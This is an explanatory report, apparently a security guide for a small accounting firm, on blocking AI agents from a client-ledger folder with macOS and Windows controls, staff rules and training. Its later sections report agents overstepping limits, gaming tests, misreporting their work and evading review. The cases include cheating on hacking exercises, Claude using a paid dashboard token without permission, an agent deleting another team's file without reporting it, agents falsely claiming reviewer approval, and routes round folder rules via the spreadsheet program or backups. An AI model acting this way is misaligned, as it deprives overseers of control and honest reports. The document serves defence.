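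Figma had introduced a file rule months earlier that let only the browser read its cookies, and it did not disrupt anyone's work. A cookie file is an easy case because almost no other program needs it, while many more programs have a legitimate need to read a folder of ledgers.

### Backup, search, antivirus and sync programs

Four kinds of program will appear in almost any audit log because they open nearly every file. The firm shouldn't approve them as a group, since each creates a different risk.

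A backup program needs only read access, except when someone restores a file. For a restore, the firm can temporarily allow the program to write, or have it restore to another folder and have an employee move the file in Finder. Backups can fail without anyone noticing. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, Elliott, the Apple engineer, advised the developer of a backup program to try opening a few critical locations before each backup. He recommended running this check in the same helper process that makes the backup, because security software can block a program even if it has Full Disk Access.

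Spotlight has to read the ledgers if staff want to search their contents. North Pole Security includes two Spotlight processes, `mdworker_shared` and `mds`, in a sample rule for browser cookies, and notes that `mds` has read cookies only since macOS 26.3. A rule that worked before that update would therefore have started to log or block a part of macOS. An agent that can run Spotlight searches may also learn which ledgers contain a client's name without opening any of them. The firm should test this, and exclude Clients from Spotlight if necessary.

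Antivirus software must read files to scan them, and may need to delete or move an infected one. Sophos' *Privacy preferences policy control (macOS device policy)* describes a setting that lets the company's product read mail, messages and Time Machine backups for everyone on the Mac. Addigy's *Creating a PPPC MDM payload for Full Disk Access* warns that many security products run several processes with different identifiers, so one entry may not be enough. Some products also upload suspicious files for analysis, so the firm should check whether they could upload a client's ledger.

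A sync program needs to read, write and delete files. If the firm approves it, the firm also accepts whatever access other programs have to the synced copies.

### A trial at a 40-person firm

All the figures in this example are invented. During a trial of ten working days, Santa logged 31 programs opening Clients on the firm's 40 Macs:

| Programs | Seen | Kept | Why the firm removed the others |
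|---|---|---|---|
| Office and accounting programs | 9 | 6 | Staff had opened ledgers in them by accident |
| Parts of macOS, such as Finder and Spotlight | 7 | 5 | Nobody needed them in this folder |
| Backup, antivirus and sync programs | 5 | 4 | An employee was syncing to a private account |
| Interpreters and command-line tools | 5 | 0 | An agent could direct any of them |
| AI agents | 3 | 0 | Their work didn't require client files |
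| A photo organiser and a music player | 2 | 0 | They were scanning the whole disk |
| **Total** | **31** | **15** | |

One of the interpreters was Python, which ran the Friday payroll script. The IT manager turned the script into a small signed program that can do nothing else, and added it as the sixteenth entry. An agent could still start that program, so the program saves its totals inside Clients, where the agent can't read them.

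In the first four weeks of enforcement, Santa wrongly refused 46 legitimate requests:

| Cause | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| A month-end reporting program that nobody ran during the trial | 18 |
| A new helper program in an update to the PDF reader | 14 |
| A tax program that two employees use once a quarter | 8 |
| Restoring files from a backup | 6 |

Each refusal took about 15 minutes of an employee's time, or 11.5 hours in all. The IT manager spent 90 minutes on each of the four causes, or 6 hours. The total of 17.5 hours is about 26 minutes per employee. In later months, the firm had about six refusals each month from two causes, which took 4.5 hours a month, or 54 hours a year.

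More than half of the 46 refusals involved programs that staff hadn't used during the trial. A trial that included the end of a month would have prevented 18 refusals, and one practice restore would have prevented another 6.

sysdesign-wiki reports that 95% of Figma's users had no more than about three or four blocks a week once the rollout settled. The invented firm had about one refusal per employee in four weeks. Because Figma was controlling every program on its laptops, a rule for one folder should cause fewer interruptions.

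### When a permitted program updates

Of the firm's 16 entries, 11 are for programs from outside Apple, and most of these update every few weeks. How much work this causes depends on how the rule identifies them:

| What changes | Hash rule | Path rule | Signature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version replaces the old one in the same place | Stops matching | Still matches | Still matches |
| The new version goes into a folder named after its version number | Stops matching | Stops matching | Still matches |
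| The update adds a helper program | Doesn't cover the helper | Covers it only if the rule names the whole folder | Covers it only if the rule is broad enough |
| The product moves to a new developer account | Stops matching | Still matches | Stops matching |
| The update adds an AI assistant to the same program | Stops matching | Still matches | Still matches |

The situation in the first row is by far the most common, so signature rules are the best default for this firm. Path rules would also survive most updates, but they accept any program that someone puts in an approved location. Microsoft's command for allowing an app through controlled folder access uses the app's full path, so an update that changes the path can leave the program unable to save.

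The PDF reader's helper caused trouble because it had its own signing identifier. The IT manager could approve everything from that developer, but that could allow too much. In an example from sysdesign-wiki, a rule for all of LogMeIn's programs also allowed its remote-access tool. A wildcard can be narrower. The sample rule for browser cookies combines Google's Team ID with `com.google.Chrome*`, which covers Chrome and its helpers but not Google's other products.

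Hash rules need automation at a larger scale. Figma used them for programmers' tools, generating about 80,000 rules from roughly 200 package definitions and checking for new versions every 30 minutes. A new laptop could take several minutes to download them all, and if the connection dropped, Santa might block Chrome or Slack. Figma fixed this by storing permanent rules for the most important programs on each laptop.

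A hash rule is clearly better for keeping AI out only in the last row of the table, where an update adds an assistant to the spreadsheet program. The rule blocks the new version until someone approves it. The firm can get much of this benefit with less work by checking its few office programs for new AI features at each review.

### Who should approve an exception

Two people should approve a program before it goes on the list. The partner responsible for client data decides whether the program needs the ledgers, and the IT manager checks its signature and writes the narrowest entry that works. Each needs a deputy, because an employee who can't open a tax return on the day of a deadline will look for a way around the rule. An exception for a single job should have an end date.

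Larger companies often let employees approve their own programs. At Figma, a blocked user got a Slack message and could approve the program for that laptop after automated malware checks. Users resolved more than 90% of blocks this way. If the program later received Accessibility or Full Disk Access, another system removed that permission until the security team had reviewed it. North Pole Security sells similar self-service approval and a stricter version that also requires the manager's approval.

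Self-service is reasonable for deciding whether a program may run, but it would defeat the rule on Clients. A well-known AI agent will pass a malware check because it isn't malware. An agent that can control Slack could press the approval button itself. The firm should therefore accept approvals only from a device the agent can't use, or require a fingerprint.

### Central management on the Mac

The firm manages its Macs with a device management service, which lets an administrator change settings on all of them remotely. The administrator can send a profile of privacy permissions that identifies each program by its code signature. Apple says that if a Mac receives two such profiles, the more restrictive settings apply.

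| Permission | What an administrator can do on macOS 27 |
|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Grant or refuse it without asking the user |
| Desktop, Documents, Downloads, and network or removable disks | Grant or refuse access without asking the user |
| Screen recording | Refuse it, but not grant it |
| Camera and microphone | Refuse them, or suggest that the user allow them |
| Accessibility | Suggest that the user allow it, according to Apple |

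Apple's documentation is inconsistent about the second row. The profile has settings for these folders, but Apple's *App privacy access settings* says that device management can't restrict Files & Folders. The administrator needs to test what the profile does on the firm's version of macOS.

A silent grant is useful for the backup program because 40 employees don't have to find the right switch themselves. It would be dangerous for an AI agent or Terminal, because it also skips the warnings Apple has been adding. According to Tsai, System Settings in macOS 27.3 describes Full Disk Access as intended only for apps that copy or scan all of a user's data. Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications* recommends granting it only for a legitimate operational need and regularly checking the list of apps that have it.

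The largest change for administrators in 2026 was to Accessibility, the permission that lets one program control others. Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates* announced in June that macOS 27 would no longer let a profile grant it. Instead, the organisation suggests permissions, and the user sees a single dialog when first opening the app, with the organisation's reasons and "Allow" as the default button. A user who chooses "Not Now" gets the usual separate requests later. Apple's *AppSettings* says the user can change the permissions afterwards, and that on the Mac the feature works only for apps built with AppKit, Apple's toolkit for programs with windows. The feature therefore can't help a background service or a command-line agent.

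In the forum thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, developers whose products depend on the Accessibility permission reported mixed results when they tested the change. A participant called sa_i reported that the fifth beta accepted the old profile and applied its Full Disk Access grant but silently ignored its Accessibility grant, although the profile looked complete. Another participant found that the old Accessibility grant worked on a newly erased Mac, and later posts said it worked in the sixth beta, with a switch that users could turn off. Quinn, the Apple support engineer, wrote, "We really want the user to be in control here."

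For the bookkeeper's firm this is mostly good news, because an agent with Accessibility permission can control the spreadsheet program. However, new dialogs also appeared for programs that administrators had already approved. In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* (dmccluskey, 2026), an administrator still asking about them after the September release suspected that old Accessibility settings had to move to the new Device Control and Data Access permission. macOS 27.3 splits that permission again, so the firm should repeat its tests when Apple releases the update.

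macOS 27 also lets administrators allow or block programs from running, without a product such as Santa. An entry on the allowed list needs a CDHash or a Team ID, while one on the blocked list can use just a signing identifier. If a program is on both lists, macOS blocks it. The firm could use this to keep unapproved agents from starting, but the lists don't control which files a program may open.

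### Central management on Windows

On Windows, an ordinary desktop program already has the user's access to files, so administrators mainly use central management to remove access rather than grant it. The exception is controlled folder access, where adding a program to the allowed list lets it change protected files without further approval.

In November 2026, Microsoft introduced a policy in Intune that limits agents running in Microsoft Execution Containers. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* describes the policy as a ceiling on access. The administrator sets a folder to deny, read-only or read-write, for all supported agents or for one. When an agent requests a container, Windows compares the request with the ceiling, refuses anything above it, and returns enough information for the agent to adjust its request. The policy can't give an agent access to a folder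 that its developer didn't request.

This is close to what the firm wants, since one setting could deny every supported agent access to Clients. But the first version covers few agents, starting with the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. On 20 November, Nair (2026) reported in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* that the policy was still in private preview.

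Intune's block on computers with unapproved agents lasts as long as the software is installed, even if nobody is running it. The feature, which is in preview, identifies software by its installer or store package, so an administrator can't select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, a service that programmers use to install tools. Many coding agents come in one of these forms, which means a computer could have an unwanted agent and still count as compliant.

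Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, reports that a platform for building Windows security products with less reliance on kernel drivers became generally available in November. If the vendor of a firm's folder protection moves to this platform, the firm should test its rules again.

### Tests with a dummy file

Settings pages are poor evidence that a rule works. In *Full Disk access permission showed not correctly on some macOS*, a developer reported that a profile had given an app Full Disk Access while System Settings showed it as off. A better test is to create `test-ledger.xlsx` with invented figures and an unusual phrase, put it in Clients, and try to open it.

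The IT manager should run the tests in audit mode first. The agent should then succeed, and Santa should log an entry like this one, shortened from North Pole Security's format with invented details:

```
action=FILE_ACCESS|policy_name=Clients
path=/Users/bookkeeper/Documents/Work/Clients/test-ledger.xlsx
access_type=OPEN|decision=AUDIT_ONLY
pid=5210|ppid=5207|process=python3
```

If the agent fails even in audit mode, something other than the rule is blocking it, such as a missing permission for Documents. A refusal during enforcement would then reveal nothing about the rule. Once the agent can open the file in audit mode, the manager enforces the rule and repeats the tests:

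| Test | Expected result | Expected log entry |
|---|---|---|
| An employee opens the file in the spreadsheet program, changes a figure and saves | It works | An `AUDIT_ONLY` entry if the manager has set the program to "Audit"; otherwise probably none |
| The agent opens the file with its own file tool | Santa refuses | A denial that names the agent |
| The agent writes a Python script that opens the file, and runs it | Santa refuses | A denial that names Python, with a parent process ID that leads back to the agent |
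| The agent renames the Work folder | Santa refuses, if the firm enforces parent directory protection | A denial with the path of the Work folder |
| The agent gets the spreadsheet program to open the file | It works, unless another control stops the agent | The same as in the first test |

In the third test, the agent may start a shell that starts Python, so Python's parent ID will be the shell's, not the agent's. The manager should note the agent's process ID during the test and trace Python's parent processes back to it while they are still running. The last test should succeed if only the folder rule is in place, and if it does, the firm has to restrict the agent's control of other programs separately.

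The manager should also test writing and deleting, because a rule can block one kind of access and allow another. Afterwards, the manager can ask the agent for the unusual phrase as a quick check that it didn't get the contents some other way.

On Windows, controlled folder access should let an untrusted agent read a file in a protected folder but not change it. Windows logs a blocked change as event 1123. In audit mode, it logs a change that would have been blocked as event 1124. Microsoft notes that these blocks don't appear in Defender's alert queue, so someone has to look for them. Microsoft's *Evaluate controlled folder access* suggests forwarding the events from all computers to one place.

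The firm should repeat the tests after each macOS update and each change to the rules. Since version 2025.10, one invalid file rule no longer stops Santa from loading the others, according to North Pole Security's *northpolesec/santa 2025.10*. This is safer overall, but a typo in the rule for the Clients folder could now leave that folder unprotected while every other rule works.

### What the logs cannot show

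A log entry for Python shows that Python opened a ledger, but not which script it was running or what the script did with the figures. An entry for the spreadsheet program looks the same whether an employee or an agent was directing the program. If an agent reads a ledger from the screen, a backup or an online account, the rule on the Clients folder produces no entry for the agent.

Santa combines repeated audit-only violations over a four-hour period before uploading them to the management service, so one uploaded event may represent a single access or several thousand. The trial can therefore show which programs opened Clients but not how often. An empty log might mean that no program broke the rule or that the rule never loaded.

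The firm should keep a separate record of changes to the rules. Windows logs event 5007 when someone changes Defender's settings, and *Windows Defender Exploit Guard Tamper* (Bencherchali, 2022) provides a detection rule for changes to the protected folders or allowed programs. Anyone with administrator rights may be able to delete the log from the computer, so the firm should copy each event to another machine as it happens.

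## Organisational policy, staff training and the model's own training

The rule on the Clients folder doesn't stop an employee from opening a ledger and copying the figures into a chatbot through a private account. People often use "policy and training" as a single label for three different things that might help here: rules about what staff may do with AI, teaching staff to follow those rules, and the instructions and training the model receives.

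| Measure | What it covers that a folder rule can't | What a folder rule covers that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for staff | Pasting, photographing the screen, using a private AI account on a phone | An agent that opens files nobody told it to open |
| Staff training | Cases the rules don't mention, such as a summary that still identifies a client | Employees who are tired or in a hurry, and programs that run unattended |
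| Instructions to the model | The purpose of an action, such as which client a letter is for | An agent that misreads its instructions, or another agent that never received them |
| The model's own training | Harmful actions that nobody at the firm thought to forbid | Situations in which the training fails, and every program that isn't that model |

A folder rule has to name a program, a path and an action. The firm can't write "don't put one client's bank balance in another client's letter" as a folder rule, but it can give that instruction to an employee or a model. The instruction works only if the employee or model remembers, understands and follows it.

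The firm writes the instructions for its agent, usually in a settings file or at the start of a task. The AI company trained the model before the firm installed the agent, so the firm can't change that training and can only choose which model to use.

### Unapproved AI use at work

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that almost half of employees had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. Some had uploaded sensitive company information to free public tools. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so part of the problem may be missing rules rather than disobedience.

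The survey relies on self-reporting, and 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI, so the true figure could be higher. It also dates from around the start of 2025, when people at work mostly used chatbots rather than agents that open files.

Jetico's *Shadow AI Agents* (2026) points out that an employee who pastes text into a chatbot chooses what to expose, whereas an agent makes that choice itself. Jetico sells software that restricts agents, and it gives no figures for its claim that most agents run without approval from IT staff.

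A staff rule can be short. The firm's might be:

1. Use only the AI tools on the firm's list, and sign in with your work account.
2. Don't paste, upload or photograph anything from Clients. If you need help with a client's figures, use a copy without names or account numbers.
3. If you aren't sure, ask the partner responsible for client data first.

A business account can come with a contract that bars the AI company from training on the firm's data, and Jetico recommends looking for such a contract. The firm can also close the account when an employee leaves. It has neither protection when employees use private accounts.

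### Evidence on security training

The best evidence on whether training changes what staff do comes from research on phishing, which uses emails to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many employers send simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. They randomly divided the employees into five groups of roughly 3,950. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

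Training helped only slightly. Trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than the control group, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points. If the accounting firm got the same result, each phishing email sent to all 40 employees would receive about 0.7 fewer clicks.

The wording of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a message about a change to the vacation policy. In the control group, 31.0% clicked on the vacation email, compared with between 29.9% and 32.0% in the four trained groups. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

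The effect was small partly because few people took the lesson. Only employees who clicked were shown one, and they spent less than ten seconds on more than half of the lessons and completed 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one and didn't finish, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. Among employees who got the static pages, the odds of clicking were 18.5% higher for each additional page completed. An employee had to keep clicking on phishing emails to complete several pages, so this probably doesn't mean that each page did harm.

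Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had finished the mandatory annual security course within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it. This suggests that taking the course recently doesn't help, but the comparison was not randomised and had no group that never took the course, so it can't rule out a lasting effect.

Two studies in other organisations found similar results. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and offered half of them a lesson after they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and Jost found that training can help a little, but mainly because it reminds people that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the content, and even the most frequent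 clickers tended to lack attention rather than knowledge.

The 1.7-point figure doesn't apply to AI use. Phishing emails deceive employees, but an employee who pastes a ledger into a chatbot does so knowingly because she wants the result. Training could work better here, because "don't paste client data" is easier to apply than "spot a forged email". It could also work worse, because following the rule makes her work take longer, while ignoring a phishing email doesn't.

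The low engagement is more likely to carry over, since an employee with a deadline has the same reasons to close either kind of lesson. If Lain and Jost are right about reminders, the firm would do better with a one-sentence reminder when an employee opens a chatbot than with an hour-long course each January. But nobody seems to have tested either in a controlled trial of AI use. Staff training also doesn't help when an agent opens a ledger on its own, because no employee decides whether to open it.

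### How reliably agents follow written restrictions

An instruction reaches the agent at that moment. The bookkeeper could tell her agent, "Never open anything in Clients." Several studies from 2026 have tested such instructions, mostly on coding and hacking tasks.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model tried each exercise under three prompts, making 1,518 runs. The first prompt had no rule against cheating. The second told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third and strictest listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

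Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs (about 167 of 506) under the first prompt to 8.5% (43) under the strictest. The instruction worked much better than phishing training does, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating. The remaining cheating involved less web searching and more probing of the testing infrastructure. An agent told not to open the Clients folder might likewise look for the same ledger on the backup disk, which would not break the instruction as written.

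Four models cheated more when Kouremetis added a prohibition to the prompt. One explanation is that an agent can learn which shortcuts exist from a list of forbidden ones. But each model had only 23 runs under each prompt, so chance could account for some of the increase.

A ban also covers only the actions its author thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests this problem by planting shortcuts in ordinary command-line tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them. Because the shortcuts are planted, software can detect when an agent takes one, without a person or another model judging the transcript.

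The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models for cheating and found it in every one. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that fell outside the task's scope or broke its explicit rules. AISI ran each model 475 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

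Afterwards, AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited. They didn't always admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. The bookkeeper therefore shouldn't rely on asking her agent whether it stayed out of Clients. Santa's log is better evidence because the agent doesn't write it.

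All these exercises involve hacking, where the aim is to find an unexpected way in. An agent that renames invoices has less reason to look for one. Still, AISI's results suggest that rule-breaking is not a fixed property of capable models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that training techniques, including alignment training, "substantially" shape the behaviour. A firm can therefore reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully.

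Using several agents together can undo some of this benefit. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with a statement that work passing the visible tests would be accepted | 33% |
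| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An empty record on a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |

In a network of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the firm's agents share notes and one records how it used the spreadsheet program to get a ledger, the firm should delete the note. Marking it as forbidden may not be enough, because in one experiment most agents copied a cheat even though it was labelled as rejected.

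### Claude's workarounds

Agents also get round restrictions outside tests that are designed to measure cheating. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken on real websites and servers:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
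- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case of the third kind. Data from a dashboard of vote counts in the US state of Georgia normally costs money, but Claude requested a token for the dashboard and used it without anyone's permission. The counts were totals, and Claude didn't open or change any voter's record.

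The fourth kind is closest to the bookkeeper's situation. The limit was part of the agent's own tool, like a permission rule in a coding agent's settings, and Claude got the same result by a route the tool allowed.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not say how many cases there were or how many transcripts it had searched. Without these figures, readers cannot tell from the report how often Claude does such things.

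Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software works reliably. It didn't rely on a new instruction to Claude. Rijo reports that the software blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and a new workaround would be a harder test.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison of rates across models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

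In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A similar agent at the accounting firm could delete last year's tax returns to make room on a disk.

Gray Swan runs each model through all 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs with cheating in each, and takes the average. The table combines its figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

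| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Runs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 41 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 |

If each of the firm's 40 employees gave an agent five tasks a day, the agents would do 1,000 tasks in a working week. At Gray Swan's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about 8 of them (0.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 41. Most of these would not involve client files, but the firm couldn't tell in advance which would.

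Only the large differences in the table are informative. If each scenario had four variants, each model would do 500 runs, and the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% would be one or two runs.

The average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 0.8%, the same as a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. The first model is much worse for a firm whose daily work resembles that one scenario.

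### Why ordinary use may differ

The estimate of 8 cheats a week assumes that the firm's tasks give an agent a chance to cheat as often as Gray Swan's do. A test of cheating has to include a way to cheat, but a task like renaming an invoice usually doesn't, so the true number would be lower.

Models may also behave better in a test because they recognise it as one. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), said it withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model can still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

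Recognising a test doesn't explain all the bad behaviour either. For its September report on the earlier security incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript so that the situation looked less like a simulation, then replayed it. The model, Claude Mythos 5, recognised that it was more likely to do real harm but still attacked. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because people don't usually instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for the attacks, but less so for the workarounds in its October report, some of which happened when Claude was only trying to fetch data.

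Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to review about 8,600 real coding sessions from two collections. It looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission, and for agents that overstated their success:

| Severe cases | Public collection | Zhang's own organisation, Transluce |
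|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In the severe cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. The two collections contain different users, projects and models, so it is hard to say why the rates differ so much. The firm would need to review its own sessions to learn its rate.

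The unit of measurement also matters. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, which found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. That rate is at least 80 times lower than 0.8%, but a completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need a hundred to finish one task. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of a workaround, about 1% of such tasks would include one.

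A model that rarely cheats on its own could still follow instructions that an attacker hides in an invoice. These rates don't cover such attacks, which Gray Swan measures in a separate test.

### Enforcement outside the model

The argument for a folder rule holds even if agents are well-intentioned and reliable by human standards. The firm can't know its agent's failure rate in advance, the rate can change with each new model, and a single failure could expose forty clients. The operating system enforces the rule in the same way whichever model the agent uses and whatever the agent has just read.

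Microsoft has adopted much of this argument. *Microsoft on securing the agentic insider*, an October 2026 post on the company's official blog, states that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them, because their training rewards results instead of an organisation's norms. The post recommends "deterministic controls" on agents, which always give the same answer to the same request.

But its main proposal is a team of "Guardian Agents" that watch everything the other agents do and step in when the risk rises. These are AI agents too, so their decisions aren't deterministic in the way a folder rule is. They could catch a harmful letter that no folder rule would stop, but could also miss one. Microsoft sells the system, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

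Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives some evidence that limits enforced outside the model hold. The company searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for models that had broken out of their sandbox. In evaluations run inside its sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach something off limits. It did find models using gaps left by people who had misconfigured the sandbox, though none of these led to a breach of an outside system. This is a reason for the firm to test its rules with a dummy ledger, because a mistake in the settings may be a bigger risk than an agent breaking through correctly configured limits.

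Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious, to detect a model's attempts to escape its test environment. It blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It is a stronger control than an instruction in the prompt, which the model can disregard, but it can only block the attempts it detects.

The main objection to strict technical rules is that they drive staff to tools the firm doesn't control. An employee whose approved agent can't open a ledger may photograph the screen and send the picture to a chatbot on her phone. The firm then loses control of the data and has no log of the transfer. The survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG makes this plausible, because it found many people who already break the rules and hide it. It doesn't show that stricter rules increase this behaviour, and there seems to be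 no controlled study that does.

The objection is much stronger against a ban on AI tools than against a rule on one folder. Under a ban, an employee who wants AI help with a letter has to use an unapproved tool. The rule on the Clients folder lets her use the firm's agent for email, letters and invoices, and it also blocks any unapproved agent she installs on her work Mac from opening that folder.

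An employee may still want help with the ledger itself. The firm can offer a permitted way to get it, such as an approved tool that works on copies with the names removed, and can answer requests for exceptions quickly. If it does neither, the objection is right, and some staff will work around the rule. This is a reason to provide a good approved tool alongside the rule, but it doesn't justify letting every agent read every client's file.

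Agents can respond to a block in a similar way. In Kouremetis's experiment, they moved from web searches to probing the infrastructure, and Claude's workarounds in October also began when it wasn't allowed to do something. So when the firm blocks an agent from the Clients folder, it should also block the routes through the spreadsheet program and the backup disk.

### Official guidance

Government agencies broadly agree that organisations should limit what an agent can reach. They differ in which part of the system they concentrate on.

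*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, is the oldest relevant text and predates current AI agents. Its safeguards include written rules of behaviour that people acknowledge, training when they join and regularly afterwards, and least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs. The catalogue applies least privilege to users "or processes acting on behalf of users". An AI agent on the bookkeeper's laptop is such a process, so the principle already supports giving it less access than she has.

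In January 2026, Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, advised that the greatest risk with AI agents often lies in their rights to systems, tools and data, according to Jetico's summary. It advised organisations to restrict those rights to what is strictly necessary and to limit the agent's tools from the start. In June, the agency's cyber security centre added that attackers can feed manipulated information to AI systems, which can lead to data leaks or weaker security controls, as Demokraatti's *Kyberuhkien taso yhä korkealla* (2026) reports. This is another reason to restrict an agent's rights, since an agent with few rights can leak less when someone manipulates it.

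Jetico reports that in July 2026 ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, called agents on computers and in company browsers critical new targets for attack and told defenders to secure both. This advice is useful because the firm could easily overlook a browser with an AI panel when listing its agents.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) begins with the choice of task. It says agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work, and it calls security controls crucial. Renaming invoices fits that description, but sorting email fits less well because the messages can come from strangers.

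The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has published guidance on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its requests. The guidance treats the harness as a separate source of security risk, which fits how these tools work, since the model asks to open a ledger and the harness opens it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged caution with autonomous agents, according to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*. David C, who gave the centre's more specific advice, favours safeguards outside the model.

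An application-level folder rule is one way to follow the American and Finnish advice on a laptop. By itself, it wouldn't satisfy the Canadian advice, because it doesn't help the firm decide which work to give an agent.

### Matching failures to measures

The accounting firm can use the evidence to decide which measure to rely on for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Measure to rely on | Why the other measures fall short |
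|---|---|---|
| An employee pastes a client's figures into a private chatbot account | A staff rule, a good approved tool and short reminders | The employee may open the ledger, so the folder rule lets her |
| An agent opens a ledger that its task doesn't require | The folder rule on Clients | Instructions reduce the risk, but some agents disregard them |
| An agent follows hidden text in an invoice and tries to send a file from Downloads to a stranger | A sandbox that limits the agent's network connections, and no client papers in Downloads | The agent needs Downloads for its work, and its training may not stop it from obeying the text |
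| An agent gets the spreadsheet program to open a ledger | Refusing the agent permission to control that program | The folder rule permits the spreadsheet program |
| An agent puts one client's bank balance in another client's letter | Clear instructions, a separate session for each client and a person who reads the letter | The agent uses only files and actions that the rules permit |
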